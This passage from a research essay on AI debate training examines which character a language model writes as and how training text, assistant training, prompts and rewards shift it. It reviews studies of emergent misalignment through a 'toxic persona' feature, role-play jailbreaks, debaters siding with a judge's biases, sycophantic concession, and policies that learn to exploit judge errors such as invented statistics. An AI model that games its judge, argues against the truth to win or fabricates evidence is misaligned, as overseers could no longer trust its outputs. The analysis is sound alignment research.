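The order of the text also matters, and the rule has no term for order. Before assistant training, the late insertions had larger effects than the full set, though they used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, got a different result on some tests. They inserted short first-person reflections, written by another model to follow a list of principles, into about a tenth of their documents, which added only 0.55% to the tokens. On moral dilemmas,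 a model trained on the reflections from the start did 19 percentage points better than one trained on them only at the end. In a smaller model, the advantage was only about four points. For resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), late insertion worked at least as well. There seems to be no general answer yet on whether early or late text has more effect.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their synthetic documents closely resembled the test. Fiction about virtuous AIs had a much smaller effect. Their experiment shows that training text can greatly change which character a model writes as, but not that anyone could predict the size of the change from a character's share of the text.

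### Is the truth-seeker one character?

The rule treats the truth-seeker as one character with one share of the text. But a careful doctor and a careful historian write about different things, and a model might learn them as separate characters. If so, a cue that raises one's chance of speaking would not raise the other's.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, argued that models do connect them. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on unrelated questions of the same kind. Its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia, as a control, brought no improvement. A simple classifier, given the model's internal state before it began to answer, could also predict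 somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on equations from seven invented agents, using four operators that each had a true and a false meaning. Three of the agents used every operator. In one corpus, two of these three were nearly always right and the third nearly always wrong. In the other, each of the three was right about only two of the operators, with little overlap between them. The other four agents, which were the same in both corpora, ranged from consistently wrong to consistently right and never used the fourth operator. Only networks trained on the first corpus reliably extended the honesty of the most honest of these four, and the dishonesty of the least honest, to that operator. A general truth-seeker may therefore need the same sources to be reliable on many subjects, not just a text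 with many true statements.

In the first corpus, classifiers could read both the true and the false answer from the network's state, whichever agent was writing. This fits the idea that a persuader can have the same knowledge as a truth-seeker and use it differently.

The Alpaca result is less conclusive than it looks. Many of the questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the correct answer, and the model may have learned, in part, to disagree. Truthful answers alone also don't show that a truth-seeking character is speaking.

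### Characters as features inside the network

Emergent misalignment, in which a narrow bad habit spreads, shows more closely how a character takes over. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into separate features. Of the 2.1 million features, one they called the "toxic persona" most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. In pretraining-style text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the ordinary model made it answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

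Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, using only a score that rewarded bad advice. The misalignment was stronger in a model without safety training than in one with it, though safety training had made no clear difference when the models learned by imitation. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. Models also learn from their own answers in debate training, so this is a hint that starting weights matter there too, but the experiment had no judge to persuade and no opponent.

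In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text behind such features. They found similar features in four open models and ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated those features. The top documents were mostly blogs and opinion posts on political or morally loaded topics, and fan pages about fictional characters. In the Llama model, the feature that caused the most misalignment was one for propagandistic praise. Strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, a habit of truth-seekers, reduced a misaligned Gemma model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

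How often a feature was active had almost no relation to how much misalignment it could cause (a correlation of 0.17 across 23 features). This fits the distinction between share and salience only loosely, because steering sets a feature's strength directly, bypassing any effect of how common the feature is. The link to documents is also only a correlation, and Vetter and colleagues had to use a substitute corpus because the companies don't publish their training text.

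In their last experiment, fine-tuning on the human-written pages did not make the models coherently misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from those pages did, at rates of up to about 11%. The villain may already be in the network, but training has to connect it to the role of an assistant answering a user.

### The debater usually starts as an assistant

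Debate training usually starts from a model that has already had assistant training, because a raw pretrained model might not follow the rules or even stay on the question. Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning as another possible way to condition a predictive model, so in the rule it acts roughly like a long extra prompt with its own ratio. If assistant training favoured the truth-seeker by 50 to 1 on health questions, the 10 to 1 odds in the first vitamin example would become 1 to 5.

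*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped where assistant training leaves a model. Its method resembles that of Chen and colleagues (2025), who identified directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits, called persona vectors. They showed that post-training can push a model along these directions, often unexpectedly. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In every model, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant was close to the professional end.

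Much of this direction exists before assistant training. When the researchers ran the same responses through the base version of one model, they found nearly identical main directions. Pushing base models towards the Assistant end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, and less likely to give a religious purpose. Assistant training therefore seems to make the model more likely to speak as a kind of helpful professional it had already learned from its training text.

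That should reduce the weight on some persuaders. In two of the three models, the zealot was among the roles least like the Assistant. But Lu and colleagues also list the lawyer, who is paid to argue one side, among the roles near the Assistant end, along with the researcher. If assistant training raises the chances of the lawyer and the researcher by the same factor, the odds between them remain as the training text and the prompt set them. Corpus shares could then still affect the choice between two professionals, even if they no longer have much effect on the choice between a professional and a zealot. This is an inference from where the roles lie in the network, and Lu and colleagues did not test it.

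Assistant training also has a fairly loose hold on models, so a strong cue can bring back a character that the training has made unlikely. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis. Requests for coding or editing help kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular author's voice drew them away. Jailbreaks that assigned the model a harmful role succeeded 65–89% of the time, whereas the same harmful questions without a role got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

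Tice and colleagues measured how much of a difference in training text survives assistant training. Before assistant training, the model with ordinary text had eight times the odds of making a misaligned choice as the model with good examples throughout. Afterwards it still had about five times the odds. But assistant training reversed the difference between the ordinary model and the one with bad examples throughout, which ended up making misaligned choices 27% of the time, against 41% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Their assistant training was mild by commercial standards. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned other risks, which may be why it hardly changed the ordinary model. Minder and colleagues add that a character from pretraining helps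 less when the assistant training doesn't match it.

A character's share of the corpus is therefore a poor predictor of which character opens a debate. It might give a rough first guess for a raw model with a neutral prompt. For an assistant it is less reliable, because later training can shrink or even reverse a difference in the text, and the effect of that training varies with the prompt. A developer can get a better estimate by sampling a few hundred opening speeches from the starting policy, on questions with known answers and with each side assigned in turn, and counting how many include an admission that the assigned side is wrong.

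## Does a debate prompt call up the competitive debater?

Telling a model to win a debate makes it argue like a competitive debater. It is much less clear whether words such as "debate", "opponent" and "judge" would do so without the instruction to win. Nearly all experiments so far have changed the words and the instruction together, and those that come closest to separating them suggest that the words alone have a small effect.

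The difference matters for designing debate training because a developer can delete an order from a prompt, but any honest description of a debate has to mention two sides and someone who decides between them. If that language occurs mostly in school debating, courtroom and partisan text, then by the prompt-odds rule it would give extra weight to characters who defend a side, even if the developer wanted a careful expert. This could be called the genre-cue hypothesis.

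### What debating tournaments reward

In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue over one broad resolution for a whole year, such as a reduction in US arms sales. Roush and Balaji (2020) explain in *DebateSum* that students prepare both sides and argue each equally often in a tournament. A student's position in a round therefore isn't evidence of the facts or of what the student believes. The format makes the debater a persuader, even if the same student is honest outside tournaments.

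Rounds are usually decided by technical details of the evidence, so debaters present as much of it as they can to improve their chances of winning. Many read at about 300 words a minute, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post by a former debater. Speaking last is also an advantage, because nobody can answer the final speech. The rules ban new arguments in the final four speeches so that a team can't save its best point for the end.

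Debaters often write a claim first and then look for a source that fits it, as Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenDebateEvidence*. A truth-seeker would start with the sources and then form the claim. But debaters also judge evidence by whether the source says what the claim says, how credible its author is, and how well the argument holds up against obvious replies. Policy debate rewards a persuader who has real sources. Lincoln-Douglas debate involves more moral philosophy and Public Forum debate less evidence, so "competitive debater" may cover several characters.

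### How much debating text is public

OpenDebateEvidence contains 3.5 million documents that American school and college teams used between 2014 and 2022. The documents average 5,270 characters, so they total about 4.6 billion tokens at roughly four characters per token. Most are near-copies, because teams reuse each other's evidence. The deduplicated version keeps 756,178 of 4.8 million rows, or about a billion tokens if the average length is the same. That is less than 0.04% of the size of the English registers in HPLT. DebateSum, an earlier collection from summer debate camps, has 187,386 documents and 101 million words.

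Very little of this is in a debater's own voice. Each document, known as a "card", consists of an excerpt from an article or report with a debater's claim at the top. In DebateSum, the average claim has 14 words and the average excerpt 520. Debaters therefore wrote only about 2.6 million of the words in the claims and excerpts, and professors, journalists and officials wrote nearly all the rest. Debaters also show their bias in which parts they underline to read aloud, but a plain-text copy would lose the underlining. Training on these cards would expose a model to almost none of what debaters say to each other.

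Court hearings contain actual speeches for both sides, but they are only some of the transcripts, which together make up 2.5% of web text in Wettig's count. Roush and Balaji also mention debate.org, procon.org and debatepedia.org, but don't give the sites' sizes. They also mention search engines, built from such sites, that hold at least as many arguments as DebateSum.

Even if competitive debating makes up a small share of pretraining text, the genre-cue hypothesis could still be right, because a distinctive phrase can bring up a rare kind of text. But "debate" and "judge" are not very distinctive, since physicists debate the nature of dark matter and judges award prizes at vegetable shows. If other kinds of organised disagreement were ten times as common as competitive debating, a prompt's wording would have to be more than ten times as likely in a debating round as in those other kinds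 to favour the debater.

### Seminars, referees and agreeable assistants

Scientific peer review also has a claim, an objection, a reply and an editor who decides. Seminars and proof checking have roughly the same structure. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the argumentation theorists Walton and Krabbe. In a persuasion dialogue, each party tries to convince the other of its own thesis, whereas in an inquiry the parties share the aim of finding out whether something is true. A prompt about two speakers and a judge could call up either kind of dialogue.

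The model may also stay in its assistant character when asked to debate. Assistant training gives a lot of weight to a helpful professional, and a debate prompt looks much like any other work request. The fault of such a debater would instead be agreeing too readily. David Africa, a former debating champion who has run a few AI debate experiments, replied to the forum post that AI debaters struggle to argue aggressively and tend to be "too sycophantic and eager to agree". *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) cites a study in which debaters disagreed less as a debate went on, and performance declined along with the disagreement. In a 2026 debate training run, debaters with no assigned sides often agreed, though the prompts also contained a note about truth-seeking whose effect was not tested.

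*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that in earlier attempts, models failed to engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds. The researchers therefore used only opening statements, which each debater wrote without seeing the other's. They were working with Claude 2, so these failures probably reflect the limits of models in 2023 more than the character the models were writing as.

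An agreeable assistant isn't a truth-seeker either, since it may concede to bad objections as readily as to good ones. Counting concessions alone therefore wouldn't distinguish an agreeable assistant from a truth-seeker.

### Should AI debates copy tournament rules?

The forum post proposes that they should. The writer had been reading about a project that trained debaters through self-play, in which the critic learned to save its most valuable criticism for the final turn. Policy debate has rules against this. Each speaker gives a "constructive" speech of eight or nine minutes, followed by three minutes of cross-examination, and later gives a rebuttal of five or six minutes, which can't include new arguments. The affirmative side speaks first and last, and has the burden of proof.

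The replies were mostly sceptical. Africa thinks human debating teaches more about how AI debate could fail than about how it could succeed. Debaters talk very fast and misuse phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward it. Another former debater, who now works on AI debate, wrote that in the most competitive formats the teams often don't debate the announced resolution. This commenter suggested requiring each side to set out its whole case at the start and allowing later speeches only to answer something new. A debater would also need some reward for conceding.

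Africa considered training models to write as aggressive debaters, but warned that the aggression might spread to their other behaviour and that they might learn to exploit the judge. Copying tournament rules could carry a milder version of this risk. If the genre-cue hypothesis is right, a prompt full of "affirmatives", "constructives" and "rebuttals" would suggest a competitive debater more strongly than the plain word "debate". Developers could avoid this by keeping the ban on late arguments but dropping the tournament vocabulary.

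### When the judge has opinions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied which side of a debate a model chooses. They put 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Then they told each model it would have to convince a judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each judge's personality to clash with the model's answer. For example, a model that had put duty above revenge faced a vindictive judge who liked vigilantes.

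All four models frequently switched to the side that suited the judge when the prompt described the judge's personality, but rarely when it didn't. This is what a persuader would do, since an honest expert's opinion wouldn't depend on who was listening. But the prompt also said the goal was to convince the judge and win the game, so an obedient assistant that had never read any school debating might have made the same choice.

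Carro and colleagues also asked the same question in a consultancy setting, which partly tests the effect of the word "debate". One prompt described an "expert debater" in a debate and the other an "expert consultant" in a "consultancy game", but both told the model to convince the judge and win. When the judge had a personality, the two OpenAI models switched sides more often as debaters, while Claude and Gemini switched more often as consultants. If the word "debate" reliably called up a partisan, all four should have switched more often as debaters. Without the judge's personality, the two prompts gave almost the same results, except that GPT-4o switched slightly more often as a debater. This is weak evidence against the genre cue, because the models switched so rarely in this condition that there was little room for a difference, and their choice of side doesn't show how they would have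 argued.

The debates can't show whether the models would have conceded anything, because the prompts forbade it. Models won more often when they defended the side they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, without knowing which one matched the model's belief, it rated the arguments against that belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Assigning a model a side it rejects may therefore bring out more of the competitive debater's manner.

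Speaking last helped here too. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker in every pairing of models but one. The judge also seems to have leaned strongly towards one side of a question regardless of who argued it, since it chose the same side about 85% of the time when different debaters repeated the debate.

### What happens when the instructions change

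The closest thing to a framing experiment is *Advising or Convincing?* by Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026). They took 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, and first forced each of six models to choose a side. In fresh conversations, they asked the model for the strongest good-faith argument for a given side, for help with a hypothetical question on which the user leaned one way, or for advice on a decision the user was facing. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it supported. The researchers used these scores to calculate how far a reply moved when the requested side changed, with 4 as the maximum.

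Models asked to argue a side averaged 3.87, and their own opinions barely showed. As advisers, they were less responsive to the user's side and differed greatly from one another. For example, on public policy, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached no verdict in about 88% of its replies. Models also presented a view as their own in 99% of replies when arguing a side, compared with 15% when advising.

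The models kept their original opinions while advocating. In the three models whose internals the researchers could inspect, a simple classifier could still tell whether the model agreed with the side it was defending. Pushing the internal state against the model's own side reversed its replies to hypothetical questions in two of the three, but left its advocacy unchanged. This shows how completely a prompt can change the way a model answers. But the advocacy prompt explicitly told the model to argue only one side, there was no opponent, and the researchers used only one wording for each framing.

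Accuracy can be measured only on questions with right answers. Chen and colleagues measured it on a task of this kind, in which two models discuss whether a response by GPT-4 contains a mistake and a judge decides. They compared competitive debate, in which each debater tries to win, with a consensus-seeking version and a collaborative one. The table gives each version's score out of 100, averaged over ten runs. The score combines the share of mistakes the judge catches with the share of flagged responses that do contain a mistake, and gives more weight to the first.

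| Debaters (the first model also judges) | Better debater working alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Nobody trained or rewarded these debaters for winning. The competitive prompt only described a contest, yet the debaters misstated the task's requirements and called acceptable work "fundamentally flawed". So a prompt alone can produce something very like the competitive debater and greatly reduce accuracy.

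The collaborative prompt kept most of the tournament vocabulary. It still called the model an "expert debater", gave it a side to defend and mentioned a judge. But it also asked for "collaborative truth-seeking" and told the model to adopt its opponent's valid points and name a possible flaw in its own argument. The score was 12 to 37 points higher than in competitive debate. If words like "debater" and "judge" were enough to bring up a stubborn partisan, this prompt should have brought one up too.

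The two prompts differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the stated goal. For example, the collaborative debaters had to quote their evidence and state their confidence. Removing those two requirements and the self-criticism lowered the score by less than a point for one pair of models. The collaborative version also skipped the debate whenever the two models already agreed. Competitive debate improved under the same rule but still scored lower than collaborative debate for every pair.

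Asking for evidence isn't enough to produce a truth-seeker. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), models tried to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using randomly chosen instructions. The most persuasive instruction was to focus on facts and evidence. With it, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78%. This looks much like the tournament debater reading out evidence at 300 words a minute. However, every instruction asked for persuasion, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the same model would have been as an honest adviser.

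Models in a debate also seem to have a partisan's confidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes 60 policy debates among ten models, which privately estimated their chances of winning after each round. The average estimate should be 50%, since only one side can win, but it began at 72.9% and rose to 83% by the final round. Without a comparison between debate and some other framing, though, the result could reflect language models' general overconfidence.

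Studies of smaller changes in wording disagree. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 126 scientific papers, and three neutral rewordings of the task did not change the study's conclusions about the model's biases. An explicit instruction to give weight to style did, creating a strong preference for native-sounding English. By contrast, in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), changing the label on the source of a wrong answer from "Person1" to "Expert1" raised the rate at which models changed their answers for the worse from 57.4% to 79.4%. But that label described a source the model was reading, not the character it was writing as.

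### How to test the words alone

A direct test is hard to find in the literature, but it would take fairly little compute because it needs no training. Researchers would keep the questions, facts, length limit and judge the same, and change only the vocabulary of the prompt. Five versions of the prompt might look like this.

| Setting | The model is | The other speaker is | The decision belongs to |
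|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | a debater | the opponent | the judge |
| Court | counsel | opposing counsel | the court |
| Peer review | the author | the referee | the editor |
| Consultation | an expert | a second expert | the client |
| Neutral | speaker 1 | speaker 2 | the reader |

Each version should be tested with the goal of winning, with the goal of helping the decision-maker reach the right answer, and with no stated goal. This would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the stated goal. Each of the 15 combinations also needs several paraphrases, since any single prompt has its own quirks. The questions should have known answers that the model usually gets right when asked directly, so that a false claim is more likely to come from the character than from ignorance. For each question, the model would defend the right answer once, the wrong answer once, and an answer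 of its own choice once.

The other speaker should follow a script containing one sound objection and one unsound one. Researchers could then score the model by the share of sound objections it concedes minus the share of unsound ones. A truth-seeker would score close to 1. A competitive debater who concedes nothing and a sycophant who concedes everything would both score 0, but their total number of concessions would tell them apart. The script should appear in the same place in every prompt, because models may give way more easily when a counterargument comes as a user's reply than when they compare two answers side by side. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes an experiment to test this hypothesis.

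Researchers could also measure honesty by how often the model invents facts or admits that its assigned side is wrong, and by which side it defends when free to choose. For style, they could count claims per hundred words and rate hedging from 0 to 4, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does. They should measure style and honesty separately, because a model that hedges an answer it knows well is only imitating a careful speaker.

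The test should include a base model and the assistant trained from it. For the base model, each setting would have to be written as a document it can continue, such as the transcript of a tournament final or a referee's report with the author's reply. To detect a rise in concessions from 20% to 30% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 300 answers per prompt, and more if many answers are to the same question.

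If the genre-cue hypothesis is right, debate and court vocabulary should lower the concession score even when the stated goal is the same. The effect should be largest in the base model and in prompts that state no goal. If the assistant character persists, the assistant's behaviour should depend mainly on the goal and hardly at all on the vocabulary. Peer review might also be less truth-seeking than it sounds, since authors who reply to referees want their papers accepted. The researchers would record the judge's verdicts without training on them, so the answers would show how likely each character is when reward training begins.

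## Which character does a reward reach first?

Training can reward only what the model writes, so a reward first reaches the character that already writes most of the answers. A rarer character may still overtake it if the judge rewards it more. Whether it does depends on the reward gap, the KL penalty, the length of training, and how much rewards vary from one text to the next. These conclusions follow from simplified mathematical models, and nobody seems to have tested them on a debater with known starting weights.

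Suppose a model writes 75% of its debate speeches as a persuader and 25% as a truth-seeker. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0. Persuaders win 50% of their debates and truth-seekers win 60%. These numbers are invented. Real judges may prefer persuaders, and the reward would then favour them under the same equations.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward writes only the text that scores best, or only the few that tie for best. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Many developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, so that training tries to maximize

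J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and E[r(x)] is the average reward of the texts that π writes. KL(π, π₀) is the average of log[π(x)/π₀(x)] over the same texts. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the model more often writes texts it used to write rarely. β sets the penalty for each unit of change.

To find the best policy, π*, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one text to another. If π* is the best, no such move can raise J. The gain from adding probability to text x is r(x) − β log[π*(x)/π₀(x)] − β, so this quantity must be the same for every text. Rearranging gives

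log π*(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β + constant,

and taking exponentials gives the result of Korbak and colleagues:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the same steps formally, with a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a quick way to check that there is only one best policy. For any policy π, J(π) = β[log Z − KL(π, π*)], and KL(π, π*) is positive unless π and π* are the same.

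The odds between two texts are therefore their starting odds times exp(reward difference/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this form to explain reward hacking. If one text earns 0.1 more than another, its odds are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, when β = 0.05, but by only about 1.2 when β = 0.5. The reward is the judge's, so if the judge scores the worse of two texts higher, training moves probability towards the worse one.

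Only differences in reward affect the best policy. If a judge adds 0.2 to every score, the policy stays the same because the normalizing constant Z absorbs the extra factor. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, concludes that someone who sees only the policy before and after such an update can work out relative rewards but not their absolute level.

### Two judges with the same win rates

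To get from texts to characters, assume that the starting policy is a mixture, in which the model picks a character according to the prior weights and then writes a text as that character. The formula multiplies the probability of every text by exp(r/β), apart from the common factor Z. Adding up each character's texts gives

new odds = starting odds × (truth-seekers' average exp(r/β)) / (persuaders' average exp(r/β)),

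with both odds stated as truth-seekers to persuaders. The average of exp(r/β) is not the same as exp(average reward/β), and with a small β the two can be very far apart.

If a judge decides at random, giving every speech by a persuader a 50% chance of winning and every speech by a truth-seeker a 60% chance, then all of a character's speeches earn the same expected reward. With β = 0.05, the truth-seekers' odds rise by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), or 7.4. This takes their odds from 1:3 to 7.4:3 and their weight from 25% to 71%.

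Suppose the judge is consistent, so each speech either always wins or always loses, and that 50% of the persuaders' speeches and 60% of the truth-seekers' win. As β approaches zero, losing speeches disappear, and the truth-seekers' odds rise by a factor of only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The odds favoring the persuaders fall from 3:1 to 2.5:1, which leaves the truth-seekers with a 29% share.

The table gives the truth-seekers' final weight for several values of β.

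| β | Coin-flip judge (%) | Consistent judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| 0.2 | 35.5 | 28.5 |
| 0.05 | 71.1 | 28.6 |
| 0.02 | 98.0 | 28.6 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of judge makes little difference. As the penalty weakens, the truth-seekers' share rises to 100% under the coin-flip judge but never exceeds 29% under the consistent one.

This is because the consistent judge lets the model win more without changing character. Out of 1,000 speeches at the start, persuaders write 750, of which 375 win, and truth-seekers write 250, of which 150 win. If the model drops the 475 losing speeches and keeps the rest in their old proportions, it wins every debate, and persuaders still write 375 of the remaining 525. Changing character would then gain it nothing more. Under the coin-flip judge, no persuader's speech is better than any other, so the model can win more only by writing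 as a truth-seeker more often.

Dymetman uses the term "filtered model" for the policy that keeps only the winning texts, in their old proportions. For rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. Of all the policies that always win, the filtered model is the closest to the starting policy. It also gives each character the probability that Bayes' theorem assigns to that character having written a speech, given that the speech won. As with a prompt, the new odds between two characters are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, which here is the ratio of their win rates. In this sense the reward acts like an extra prompt, though Hubinger and colleagues are less sure that models trained on human feedback still behave as predictors.

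Real judging probably falls between these extremes, since a speech may beat one opponent and lose to another. The spread of rewards can then matter more than the average. Suppose half the persuaders' speeches each have a 90% chance of winning and the other half 10%, while every truth-seeker's speech has a 60% chance. The averages are still 0.5 for the persuaders and 0.6 for the truth-seekers. If β is above about 0.77, the truth-seekers gain. Below that, the persuaders gain, and a researcher who measured only average win rates would predict the opposite. With β = 0.05, the persuaders' lead grows from 3 to 1 to about 600 to 1, because their best speeches are more likely to win than any truth-seeker's speech.

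A similar distinction applies to judges' mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, notes that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. For example, a policy can't learn to cause the mistakes a judge sometimes makes from tiredness. But if the judge believes any claim with a decimal point in it, speeches with invented statistics win reliably, so training reinforces them.

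### How quickly a rare character can grow

Training would end at the best policy if it ran long enough and worked perfectly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which the route there is easiest to follow. The characters are fixed, and training changes only their weights. Each character has a score called a logit, and its weight is proportional to the exponential of that score (a softmax). The model has no KL penalty.

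Plain policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, adjusts the logits in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. Each logit then changes at the rate

weight × (the character's reward − the average reward).

Let p be the truth-seeker's weight and Δ its reward advantage over the persuader. The truth-seeker's reward is (1−p)Δ above the average, so its logit rises at the rate Δp(1−p), and the persuader's logit falls at the same rate. The gap between the logits, which is the log odds, therefore grows at 2Δp(1−p). A change in the log odds changes p by p(1−p) times as much, which gives

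dp/dt = 2Δp²(1−p)².

The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, leaves out the weight in front of the bracket. The log odds then grow at the constant rate Δ, and

dp/dt = Δp(1−p).

Barzdukas and colleagues show that this equation results from a variant called natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits.

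The table gives the time the truth-seeker takes to reach half the weight when Δ = 0.1. The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so the times are comparable only within a column.

| Truth-seeker's starting weight | Policy gradient | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 | 11 |
| 2% | 284 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 5,064 | 69 |

Starting from 2% instead of 25% makes the wait about 12 times as long under policy gradient and 3.5 times as long under the replicator equation. For a rare character, halving the starting weight roughly doubles the wait under policy gradient but adds only about 7 units under the replicator equation. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) explain that policy gradient is slow to raise the probability of any action that has become unlikely because of the extra factor of the weight.

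With only two characters, the one with the higher reward gains on the other from the start, even if slowly, but a third character can change that. Suppose persuaders have 60% of the weight and win half their debates, truth-seekers have 5% and win 60%, and ramblers, who lose track of the argument, have 35% and win 20%. The average win rate is 40%. Under policy gradient, the persuader's logit rises at 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the truth-seeker's at 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The persuader's lead therefore widens at first, although the truth-seeker wins more often, and it starts to shrink only when the ramblers have almost gone. A developer who stopped training early would see a model that debated better than before and was more of a persuader. Under the replicator equation, the truth-seeker would gain on the persuader from the first step.

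The outcome of a tie also depends on the method. If two characters share the highest reward and a third earns less, the replicator equation keeps the odds between the tied characters constant. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under policy gradient, whichever of the two starts ahead keeps widening its lead. They leave open how far the lead grows, but their equations seem to imply that this character ends up with all the weight. The logits have a constant sum, so as the losing character's logit falls without limit, another must rise without limit, and only the initial leader's can.

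This matters for the consistent judge, which gives all winning speeches the same reward. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient would favour the winning speeches the model was most likely to write at the start. If those are persuaders' speeches, the truth-seekers' share could end well below 29%.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, has much the same dynamics. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models good answers as passing the judge at one rate and bad answers at another, with J as the difference. The weight on bad answers, q, then changes at a rate proportional to J q²(1−q)², divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If truth-seekers' speeches are treated as the good answers and persuaders' speeches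 as the bad ones, J is the reward gap, 0.1. The standard deviation stays close to 0.5 throughout, so the twelvefold delay hardly changes.

On this account, the sign of J determines which character wins in the end, and its size affects only how long that takes. Rad and colleagues estimate that a judge with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one, so a judge with J = 0.1 would need about ten times as many. They also stress that a character with zero weight stays at zero, because every term in the equation is multiplied by the character's current weight. A real model gives every text some probability, but a probability of one in a billion is effectively zero for any practical length of training.

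The replicator equation also connects training time to the KL penalty. Its solution is

odds(t) = odds(0) × exp(Δt),

which is the coin-flip judge's formula with t in place of 1/β. Training for 20 units of time with no penalty takes the truth-seekers to the same 71% as training to completion with β = 0.05. Stopping early can therefore protect the starting weights in much the same way as a penalty does.

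But these equations keep Δ fixed. With a consistent judge, training also makes each character's losing speeches rarer, which closes the gap between the characters. If the replicator equation applies to individual speeches, then after 5 units of time persuaders win 99.3% of their debates and truth-seekers 99.6%, so the remaining gap barely changes the balance between them.

### Eight answers at a time

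The equations describe average behaviour, as if the model tried every kind of answer at every step. In practice, GRPO often samples only eight answers per prompt. A character with weight w appears at least once in a group of eight with probability 1 − (1−w)⁸. This probability is 94% for a character with a weight of 30%, and 15% for one with a weight of 2%. The 2% character would need groups of about 140 answers to reach 94%.

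A group can also teach the model something without containing the rare character at all. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer wins or every answer loses, because then no answer differs from the average. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of N answers contains both wins and losses but no example of a particular kind of good answer:

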